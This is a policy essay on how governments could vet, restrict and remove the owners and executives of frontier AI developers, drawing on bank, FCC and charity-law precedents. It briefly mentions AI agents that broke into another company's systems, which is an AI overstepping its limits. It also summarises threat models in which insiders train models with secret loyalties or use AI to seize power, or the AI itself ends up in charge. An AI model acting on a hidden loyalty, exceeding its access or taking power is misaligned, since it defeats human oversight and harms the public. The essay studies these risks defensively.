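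In 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer the company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". At SpaceX, his extra votes meant that nobody could throw him out. Those votes also make a hostile bid or a foreign takeover almost impossible without his consent, so a law that stripped founders of their extra votes would make some other kinds of capture easier.

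### What the FCC did about the merger

SpaceX holds many FCC licences, but its purchase of xAI did not require the agency's consent. That consent is needed only when a licence, or control of the company that holds it, passes to someone else. As the buyer, SpaceX kept its licences, and Musk still controlled the company.

The FCC would probably have done little even if the deal had moved licences between Musk's companies. It calls a transfer that leaves the same person in control "pro forma", and its rules for satellite licences let telecommunications carriers complete such a transfer without prior approval. The carrier must notify the agency within 30 days and certify that this transfer and all its earlier pro forma transfers, taken together, have not changed who is actually in control. This prevents an owner from handing over a company in small steps that each look harmless.

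The FCC justified this approach in the Federal Register (1998) on the grounds that whoever keeps control of the licence already passed a public interest review when they first got it. That makes sense if the business stays much the same, but it is less convincing when a satellite company buys a frontier AI developer, because nobody asked at the earlier review whether the satellite company's owner should control powerful models.

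There is no sign that the FCC reviewed the xAI purchase separately. It did consider SpaceX's fitness three months later, when SpaceX wanted to buy spectrum from EchoStar in a $17 billion deal. Frequency Forward asked for a hearing on whether the Chinese Communist Party could direct Musk, citing Tesla's business in China and loans to his companies. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the FCC found no evidence for this and refused the hearing. The order mentions xAI in one sentence of background. It relies on earlier findings that SpaceX was qualified, citing examples from 2018 and 2024, before SpaceX owned an AI developer.

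In July 2026, by contrast, a SpaceX subsidiary needed the FCC's consent to buy a company with three wireless licences covering about 4 percent of the US population. The FCC (2026) gave the public a month to file objections. The agency was following the law in both cases, since Congress gave it authority over the airwaves but not over AI.

US merger law has a similar gap. Companies generally don't have to notify the antitrust agencies of a merger if the same person already holds at least half the votes in both. It is unclear whether SpaceX and xAI relied on this exemption. Tesla did need clearance to exchange its investment in xAI for a small stake in SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026).

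### Who controls the other developers

The table shows who controls four other developers and how control could change without an outside buyer. The figure for Meta comes from Renta. She also says Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 90 percent of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, but that figure appears to count only the shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet has reported in recent proxy statements that they hold slightly over half of all votes.

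| Developer | Who controls it | How control could shift without an outside buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with over 60% of the votes | His heirs inherit his shares |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with slightly over half of the votes between them | They fall out, or one of them dies or gives his shares away |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board changes its own membership |
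| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust that elects most of the board | Founders leave, or the trust gets new trustees |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' single share has no economic value and belongs to a company the seven of them own. New stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

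If four founders left, two of the remaining three could presumably direct 50.1 percent of the votes without anyone having bought a share.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, can change in the same way. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one empty seat. Two of them, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined since June. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that keep the trustees from having a financial interest in the company, which is a kind of private fitness rule, but no regulator approves the trustees.

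*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently override the trust. If they still can, the founders' votes would matter a great deal in any attempt.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The people with the legal right to run a company sometimes can't exercise that right. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed the directors' power to do this. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, and Microsoft had no vote on the board.

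By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to fire Altman. The board agreed to take Altman back late on Tuesday. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. He regained his seat the following March, after a law firm's investigation concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

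Sam Altman lost control of OpenAI in November 2023 and regained it within five days, but a regulator reviewing the company's ownership would have seen no change. His power came from the staff's willingness to leave with him and from Microsoft's ability to hire them.

Some of this was particular to OpenAI. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk, so their letter did not reflect loyalty alone. The directors also gave almost no explanation for firing Altman, which made it hard to support them. A board that published evidence of serious misconduct might have won. Even so, if a law had required officials to vet OpenAI's owners in 2023, they would have examined a charity and its directors, and might never have considered Altman.

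### Could insiders use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need to persuade fewer people.

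The paper identifies three dangers. First, leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Second, an insider could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which might persist when the government or the army adopted the model. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's, and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers. The people who could do these things include heads of AI developers, as well as heads of state and military commanders.

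*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says companies are likely to use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. A company that used these systems to speed up its own research could gain power that outsiders didn't notice until it threatened democratic institutions. The report recommends rules on who may use internal systems, a board to oversee that use, and reports to selected government agencies.

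The argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace most of the people a coup needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that kind of premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they are not responding to Davidson and his co-authors. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and think capability is different from power. If they are right, a coup will for a long time still need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

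Another objection is that the leader would need AI systems that reliably obey him. If developers can't yet make their systems do what they want, an attempted coup might fail, or leave the AI system in charge instead of him. He would also need a lead over competitors, whose models might otherwise be good enough to detect or resist the coup.

The proposed remedies also have drawbacks. Sharing powerful capabilities with more people makes it harder for one person to monopolise them, but gives more people a chance to misuse or steal them. Tightly limiting access could instead leave the chief executive and a few trusted aides as the only users. Access rules would therefore need to bind the company's leaders, and someone outside their control would have to read the logs.

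No one can sensibly estimate the probability of such a coup. But a milder scenario, in which an executive quietly uses an unreleased model for his own business or political ends, requires much weaker assumptions, and an ownership review would miss that too.

### Removing bank insiders

US bank regulators can remove people who already run a bank. Under section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, they can act against directors, officers, employees and individual controlling shareholders. The regulator has to show all of the following:

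- **Misconduct.** The person broke the law or a regulator's order, engaged in an unsafe practice, or breached a duty to the bank.
- **Effect.** The bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer, or the person gained from the misconduct.
- **Culpability.** The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

A removal order generally bans a person from the whole banking industry. He may not vote for directors at any insured bank, so a controlling owner keeps the value of his shares but loses the power they gave him. The same remedy would work well for an AI developer with a dominant founder, because the government would not have to find a buyer for hundreds of billions of dollars of stock.

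The regulator can also suspend someone at once if it considers this necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspended person then has 10 days to ask a court to lift the suspension. Immediate suspension avoids long delays like those in the RKO case, and quick access to a court gives some protection against an official who acts out of spite.

Regulators issue dozens of these orders in a typical year, many of them against employees who stole from a bank. They ban senior executives less often, and usually late. John Stumpf resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo in October 2016, after the bank admitted that staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. He accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million fine in January 2020. His resignation didn't protect him because regulators have six years to bring a case after someone leaves. This rule avoids the argument over jurisdiction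 that Steve Wynn had with Nevada's casino regulators.

Contested cases can take much longer. In 2013, the FDIC began proceedings against Harry Calcutt, who had run a small bank in Michigan. It banned him in December 2020, and in May 2023 the Supreme Court sent the case back because of legal errors in the FDIC's decision.

### Britain's senior managers

Britain vets people before they can run financial firms. Since 2016, nobody has been allowed to become a bank's chief executive, chair or finance chief, or take certain other senior posts, without the regulators' approval. The candidate must be honest, competent and financially sound. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so that regulators know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. The bank must check every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are still fit for their jobs.

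If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly before the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system. A similar rule could require an AI developer to name the managers responsible for access to unreleased models, for the security of model weights and for large computing contracts.

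The regulators have been reluctant to remove a sitting chief executive. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising one of his hires. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 but let him stay. He left in 2021, during an investigation into how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Financial Conduct Authority decided in 2023 to ban him from senior posts for misleading it about that relationship, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. An AI regulator that depended on whistleblowers would need to be much tougher on an executive who tried to unmask one.

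British law also covers owners who don't work at the firm. The regulator can object to an existing controller on the same grounds as a new one, suspend the voting rights on that person's shares, and ask a court to order the shares sold.

These powers would reach Musk, Zuckerberg or Altman, which a review of share purchases can't do. But a regulator who removed a popular founder could face a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023. An industry-wide ban would help, because the founder could not move to a competitor and take the staff with him. The ban would have to cover large technology companies as well as specialist AI developers, since Microsoft offered Altman a job after OpenAI's board removed him.

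## Does owner vetting make it harder to raise money?

Any review strict enough to stop a bad owner also gives some good investors a reason to put their money elsewhere. For a frontier AI developer, the direct effect would probably be small, because very few investors own a large enough stake to need approval. A vague rule could deter more investment than a slow one, since it can worry investors who would never have to file anything. The best evidence comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when US banks badly needed capital and the law on who controls a bank kept some of it out.

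### What investors and companies pay

Delay and fees are the easiest effects of vetting to measure. Reviews of bank buyers usually take about two months, and CFIUS charges at most $300,000 for a full notice. Lawyers may charge more. Even a $3 million bill is only 0.15 percent of a $2 billion investment, but it would put off someone who wanted to invest $10 million.

Nobody knows how many investors stay away because they would have to reveal their finances or name the people behind a fund, since those investors never apply and leave no record. The Federal Reserve noted in its 2019 draft of the control rule that others invest but keep their stakes small enough to avoid counting as controllers. A bank still gets their money, but it has to find more investors to raise the same sum.

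Existing shareholders can lose in two other ways. With fewer rival bidders, they get a lower price when they sell. Vetting can also protect bad managers, who have less to fear from a takeover. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studied American factories after states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Wages rose, companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell. Other economists doubt that the laws caused all this, because many companies already had strong takeover defences. The laws also hindered both good and bad bidders, so a review that stopped only bad ones should do less harm.

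Foreign takeovers of US companies in security-sensitive industries became rarer after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007, according to Godsell, Lel and Miller's *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization* (2023). But AI developers mostly raise money by selling minority stakes, so the number of takeovers is weak evidence of how much vetting would raise their cost of capital.

### Banks short of capital in 2008

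In 2008, banks were losing money on mortgages, and private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy companies, had plenty of cash. According to Mondaq (2008), the main obstacle to the funds investing in banks was the risk that a fund would become a bank holding company, which might have forced it to sell the retailers and factories it owned.

So the funds took small stakes. In April 2008 the private equity firm TPG led a $7 billion investment in Washington Mutual, the largest US savings association. TPG paid $8.75 a share, well below the market price, and received a board seat but not control. Depositors withdrew $16.7 billion in ten days that September, and regulators closed Washington Mutual on September 25. TPG lost about $1.35 billion.

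Three days before the closure, the Federal Reserve had issued a policy statement that let investors take larger stakes in banks without being treated as controlling them. The table compares the statement's main terms with earlier practice, drawing on Simpson Thacher's *Federal Reserve Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks* (2008) and HousingWire's *Fed's Move Has Some Recalling S&L Crisis*.

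| Term | Before | From September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes held by an investor with a board seat | Under 10% | Up to 24.9% |
| Total equity, voting and nonvoting | Under 25% | Up to a third, if the investor had less than 15% of the votes |
| Directors | Usually none for an investor with 10% or more of the votes | One, or two if a bank holding company already controlled the bank |
| Contact with management | Narrow limits, often set by passivity commitments | The investor could argue for a new strategy or a merger, but could not back its advice with threats |

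*Noncontrolling Investments in Banking Organizations* (2008), a blog post summarising a law firm's memo, identifies two important questions that the policy left open. One was whether several funds that bought a bank together, each with less than 25 percent, would count as a single controlling group. The other was whether a private equity firm could put a bank in a separate "silo" fund, so that only that fund would become a bank holding company.

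Under the new terms, Sterling Financial, a bank holding company in Spokane, Washington, raised $730 million in August 2010, including $171 million each from Warburg Pincus and Thomas H. Lee Partners. Each firm took about a fifth of the shares and a board seat, which earlier would probably have counted as control. The bank survived, and a competitor bought it in 2014.

We can't credit the policy with Sterling's survival or blame the old limits for Washington Mutual's failure. Washington Mutual had a different regulator with its own control rules, and a larger stake for TPG would not have repaid its bad mortgages. The policy's effect on fundraising as a whole is also hard to isolate, because three weeks after the Federal Reserve's statement, the Treasury announced that it would buy up to $250 billion of bank shares.

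HousingWire asked whether regulators were repeating a mistake from 1982, when federal regulators dropped a rule requiring any savings association with shareholders to have at least 400, none holding more than 25 percent. Property developers could then buy one outright and have it lend to their own projects. Hundreds of savings associations failed over the next decade, though high interest rates and weak supervision caused much of the damage. An ownership rule that keeps investment out can save far more than it costs if the investors it excludes would have used the company this way.

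### The FDIC's terms for buying failed banks

Before 2008, private investors generally could not bid for failed banks because they had no bank charter. That year the OCC began offering them "shelf" charters, provisional charters that took effect if the investors won the bidding for a bank. One of the first large deals came in May 2009, when a group that included Blackstone, Carlyle, Centerbridge and WL Ross put $900 million into the failed Florida bank BankUnited, as PERE's *Private equity seals $900m bank rescue* reported.

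The FDIC, which sells failed banks, acknowledged that the banking system needed more capital but worried about these new owners. It proposed strict conditions in July 2009. Investors complained that the conditions would make it hard to raise money, according to Morrison & Foerster's *FDIC Final Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*. The FDIC softened the conditions, and its board adopted them in August by four votes to one.

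The final terms included these:

- The bank had to hold common equity worth 10 percent of its assets for three years. The FDIC had first proposed 15 percent, and the usual standard for a well-capitalised bank was 5 percent.
- Investors could not sell their shares for three years without the FDIC's consent, and the bank could not lend to them or their companies.
- Anyone who had owned 10 percent or more of the failed bank could not bid for it.
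- Investors could not use companies in bank secrecy jurisdictions unless a regulator supervised their whole group and they agreed to supply information.

The FDIC also disliked complicated structures, such as a fund splitting its purchase among several vehicles it controlled, according to Axley's *FDIC Adopts Final Rules for Private Equity Investments in Failed Banks*. The FDIC dropped a proposal to make investors support a troubled bank financially, according to WilmerHale's *FDIC Releases Final Policy Statement Governing Private Equity Investments in Failed Banks*. Investors with 5 percent of the votes or less were exempt from the final policy unless they acted in concert.

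### How those banks did

Private equity investors bought a quarter of the failed-bank assets sold after the crisis. *Private Equity and Financial Stability* (Johnston-Ross, Ma and Puri, 2025) used confidential FDIC bidding records to compare the banks they bought with those bought by other banks. The funds tended to buy weaker and riskier banks in places where local banks were also in trouble, which would have skewed a simple comparison. The economists therefore used the details of the bids to find cases in which chance largely decided who won. In those cases, the banks that went to private equity later performed better than those that went to other banks, and their local economies benefited.

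The study also estimates the cost of excluding a class of bidders. The FDIC sells a failed bank to the bidder whose offer costs its insurance fund the least. If a private equity firm would take a bank for a $100 million subsidy and the next bidder wants $130 million, excluding the firm costs the insurance fund $30 million. Across all the sales, private equity bidders saved the insurance fund an estimated $3.6 billion, or about 5 percent of its losses, according to *Private Equity Investments and the Resolution of Bank Failures*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

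That is the cost of a complete ban. The FDIC's conditions must have cost less, since private equity kept bidding after August 2009, but the study did not estimate how many more bids the FDIC would have received without those conditions. The results also don't prove that vetting was unnecessary. The funds that bought these banks had passed a review, and most had to put in twice the usual capital, which may be one reason the banks did well.

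### Anthropic's $65 billion round

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money (Anthropic 2026). The round bought 6.7 percent of the company. A new investor would have needed about $48 billion to reach 5 percent, and could not have reached 10 percent even by buying the whole round. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that three of the four lead investors, Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks, each put in $2 billion, which would buy about 0.2 percent of the company.

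Only investors who had been buying for years held large stakes in Anthropic. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that more than 300 investors have backed the company. When it listed in November, its prospectus named only two outside investors with more than 5 percent, Amazon and Google. MGX and the other sovereign funds each held less.

The table uses thresholds of 5, 10 and 25 percent. The figures for Amazon and Google come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), and the figures for the founders' company come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

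| Investor | Share of equity | Thresholds crossed if the law counts equity | Thresholds crossed if it counts votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter, Dragoneer or Greenoaks, from the May round | 0.2% | None | None |
| Google | 13.4% | 5% and 10% | None |
| Amazon | 14.6% | 5% and 10% | None |
| Amazon, if it converted all its loan notes into shares | 23.6% | 5% and 10% | None |
| The founders' company | 0% | None | 5%, 10% and 25% |

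Amazon and Google have only nonvoting shares. If a law counted only votes, the founders' company would be the only holder in the table that needed approval, and it did not pay a comparable amount for its 50.1 percent.

A 60-day wait would have cost little. If investors expect to earn 10 percent a year, delaying Amazon's $5 billion contribution to the May round by 60 days would have cost about $82 million. Delaying the entire $65 billion would have cost about $1.1 billion, but most investors would have had no review to wait for. Amazon had also committed its money before the round, so a regulator could have finished some or all of the review by then.

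Anthropic could easily have managed without Amazon's $5 billion for two months. It reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $11 billion every 60 days, and it had large cash reserves. But a start-up with three months of cash left might have to accept a poor offer from an investor who needed no approval.

The price could also change during the wait. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. An investor that could withdraw during a review would have a strong incentive to complete the purchase if the value rose and walk away if it fell. A contract that bound the investor unless the regulator refused approval would remove most of that problem.

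Developers already accept longer waits for other reasons. Anthropic submitted its draft listing papers to the federal securities regulator on 1 June and waited 170 days, until 18 November, for them to take effect. It then raised about $118 billion from the public offering and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies.

### A few investors or all of them?

The case for a 10 percent threshold is that almost no investors would need vetting. At the listing price of $83 a share, 10 percent of Anthropic cost about $110 billion, which hardly any investor could afford. Those who could might also accept limits on their power. Amazon and Google had together invested about $51 billion without getting any voting rights, so investors will pay for a share of a developer's profits even if they can't direct it.

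The opposing argument is that investors also care about how a rule might be interpreted. The law firm Paul Hastings described the Federal Reserve's controlling-influence test as historically ambiguous and subjective, even after the 2008 statement. The law firm Cadwalader made a similar complaint about the FDIC's conditions in *The FDIC’s Statement of Policy on Qualifications for Failed Bank Acquisitions*, warning that it was unclear which investors the conditions covered and that regulators would have considerable discretion.

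Amazon's stake shows how much could depend on how the law is drafted. Its nonvoting shares generally turn into voting shares if it sells them to an unrelated buyer. Under a law that copied the Federal Reserve's rule on such shares, Amazon might have to count them as voting shares already, which would give it about a fifth of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares. At that level, Amazon would be presumed to control Anthropic if business between them was worth 2 percent of Anthropic's expenses. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, an average of $11 billion a year, so its expenses would have to exceed $550 billion a year to keep Amazon under that limit.

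Even a small discount for uncertainty could cost more than the delay. If investors had valued Anthropic 5 percent lower before the May round, at $855 billion instead of $900 billion, it would have had to sell 7.1 percent of itself to raise the same $65 billion. The extra 0.3 percent of the company would have been worth about $3 billion, more than 30 times the cost of making Amazon wait.

The 5 percent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI developers. It may well be close to zero while investors are competing to get in. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in November accepted what its prospectus called a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", and accepted that they could never outvote the holders of a majority of the votes. The same uncertainty would be more expensive for a developer that was losing money and had only one willing investor, which is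 also the kind of developer most exposed to capture.

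## What would an owner-vetting law for AI developers say, and what would it stop?

A precise owner-vetting law would worry investors less than a vague one. The closest US precedent is the review of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, in which the attorneys general of Delaware and California used charity law to set terms for who controls the company.

### How two states set terms for OpenAI

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to study the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated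 at the same time under a state law that makes him responsible for supervising charitable assets.

In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. The attorneys general dropped their objections that October in return for a list of conditions. The agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI includes these:

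- Only the nonprofit may appoint the company's directors.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or its main assets, to change its mission, or to create most kinds of new shares that vote for directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and must pay for any experts he hires to study the deal.

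The last condition resembles the notice that a buyer of a US bank must file, and in both cases an incomplete notice doesn't meet the requirement. But the agreement gives the attorney general no express power to refuse a buyer. If he objected, he would presumably have to persuade a court that the nonprofit's directors were betraying its charitable purpose. The nonprofit's rights also depend on a special class of shares, which its board can choose to give up.

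Critics doubt that the nonprofit is really in charge. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A year later, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, by the count of the advocacy website *OpenAI Report Card*, so they would in effect be supervising themselves.

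*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, notes that shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12-month period. This power is limited because the nonprofit began with 26 percent of the shares. If votes followed equity, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would have taken about 90 percent of the other votes, and the nonprofit would then have named the replacement.

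The review did little about dependence on suppliers. Fortune (2025) reports that, with the restructuring, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first.

### Why charity law doesn't cover the other developers

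State attorneys general protect charities because a charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for betraying its purpose. The law leaves control of an ordinary company mostly to its shareholders, and even in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can generally enforce the public purpose. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's original plan would have ended nearly all of the attorneys general's oversight of the business. No charity controls Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta or Alphabet, so neither office could have demanded similar terms from them.

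The states can still use general business law against any developer. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. His office alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case concerns OpenAI's conduct, so winning it would not give Bonta a say in who may own the company.

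### What the 2026 proposals say about owners

The main state laws and the federal proposals described here appear to contain no rule that would let a regulator reject an AI developer's owners. Congress has dozens of other AI bills before it, and one of them may contain such a rule (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the federal government set safety standards, examine developers and receive confidential reports on how far they have automated their research. The examiners would work much like the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks. None of these functions includes approving owners, a notable omission in a plan that borrows from bank supervision.

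Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists duties to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents, but mentions no rule on ownership.

Jayapal's charter framework, which would ban cross-equity stakes and interlocking boards, comes closest to an owner-vetting law for AI developers. But it is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company" or explain how its limits would apply to particular corporate structures, according to Broadband Breakfast.

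A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, it could end New York's disclosure duty, the only ownership disclosure written for AI developers, without replacing it.

### Which companies to cover

A law could cover developers based on the models they train or on their size. The argument for using models is that they are the source of the danger. The EU takes this approach by setting a threshold for the computing used in training.

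Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for basing regulation on the company rather than on the computing used to train a model. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less computing than the usual US threshold of 10^26 operations. With such a threshold, regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing that produced artificial training data, and developers could design their training to stay just below the line. Some dangers also come from the company itself, such as when it secretly abolishes an internal safeguard or fails to protect a valuable algorithm from spies.

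Their argument applies even more strongly to owner vetting, because an owner controls the whole company, including models it hasn't trained yet. Their sample text covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Start-ups would stay exempt until they were very large.

New York also moved towards a company test in 2026 by replacing its computing threshold for large developers with a revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Spending is the better measure for this purpose, since a developer may train a powerful model years before it earns much. The law should combine the spending of companies under common control, or an owner could avoid the law by splitting a developer into several small companies. It should also keep covering a company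 that cuts its spending but still has a powerful model.

Developers might try to escape the law by moving abroad. New York's law applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows, and a federal law could do the same across the United States. To escape it, a developer would have to give up its American customers and data centres, which few could afford to do. The law still would not reach a foreign developer with no American business.

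### What counts as control, and what starts a review

A reasonable compromise between fixed percentages and an open-ended test of influence would require any person or company to get approval at 10, 25 and 50 percent of the votes, and for any smaller stake that comes with a board seat or a veto over major decisions. The regulator could still find control in other cases, but only after publishing specific evidence.

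Purchases of shares shouldn't be the only trigger. The law could also require a review in these cases:

- **A merger under one owner.** SpaceX's purchase of xAI left Musk in control of both, but greatly changed what he controlled.
- **An exclusive licence or a transfer of model weights.** Otherwise a buyer whom the regulator had refused could license the model, hire the staff and leave the shares alone.
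- **New people at the top of a nonprofit or trust.** They can gain control of a developer without buying anything.
- **A company's first year under the law.** The regulator would review whoever already controls it.

No rule about owners, including a review of licences, can keep a model from a hostile state once the developer has published its weights for anyone to download, but the owner still decides what the company trains next.

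Reviewing existing owners would be the hardest part to enact. They bought or built their companies under the old rules, and a law that applied to perhaps a dozen well-known people would look like an attack on them. Some would certainly sue. But exempting them would protect them twice, since they would avoid the test while it kept out people who might replace them. A fair compromise would be to presume existing owners fit unless the regulator proves otherwise, and to make new buyers prove their own fitness.

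### What would make an owner unfit

There is no agreed measure of fitness to control a powerful AI model. Experts disagree about how dangerous the models are and how fast to build them, so a regulator with a broad "good character" test could reject people for their opinions. For example, a cautious regulator might refuse an owner who wanted to move faster, and its successor might refuse one who wanted to slow down.

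A short list of facts that disqualify an owner would reduce this risk. On integrity, the list could include fraud, lying to the regulator, hiding a backer and deliberately breaking a binding safety rule. The regulator couldn't use such a list to predict what an honest newcomer will do with a model. The list would stop fewer bad owners than a broad test applied with good judgment, but it would do much less harm if the regulator's judgment were poor.

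Conflicts of interest are easier to define. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also cites a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and board member Adam D'Angelo owned shares. These holdings don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal. Refusing an owner over such stakes would usually be excessive, but the regulator could require the owner to disclose them, stay out of decisions involving those companies or sell the stakes.

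The law could ban ownership by adversary governments, require individual review of other foreign investors, and make a state-backed investor requalify if its country's position changes.

A limit on concentration would stop anyone from having influence over two frontier developers at once. With such a limit, a regulator could have refused Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI because he already controlled xAI, without judging his character. Antitrust law could block some of the same deals, but its test is harm to competition, while this limit would address one person's power over several of the most capable models. Passive stakes would need an exemption, or no index fund could hold shares in more than one developer.

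### Duties after approval

An approved owner should have to report new backers, voting agreements and large loans secured by his shares. Jayapal's framework would make executives certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an owner-vetting law could extend this to ownership and conflicts of interest. California's agreement with OpenAI requires senior executives to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year.

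To catch an executive who secretly used an unreleased model, the regulator's examiners would also need access logs that the developer's leaders couldn't alter.

### Taking power away from an unfit owner

Suspending an unfit owner's votes is the quickest remedy, but it also gives other shareholders more power. In the earlier example, the founder holds 15 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 85 million shares with one vote each. An investor with 20 million of the public shares has 8.5 percent of the votes. If the regulator suspends the founder's 150 million votes, that investor has 23.5 percent and may be the most powerful shareholder. The law could have an independent trustee cast the founder's votes, or treat the investor's increase as a new event that needs approval.

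A forced sale is more permanent. Casino law shows that it can work, but a regulator would struggle to find acceptable buyers for $300 billion of shares in an AI developer. Buyers with enough money might be competitors, suppliers or foreign states. A long deadline would help, with the owner's votes suspended until the shares are sold.

The regulator would also need a way to remove managers who own no shares. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would let the government ban individual employees who broke its rules from the AI industry for ten years. Congress could adopt this power to ban individuals without the rest of the bill, which is far more drastic than owner vetting.

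### Who decides, and who can appeal

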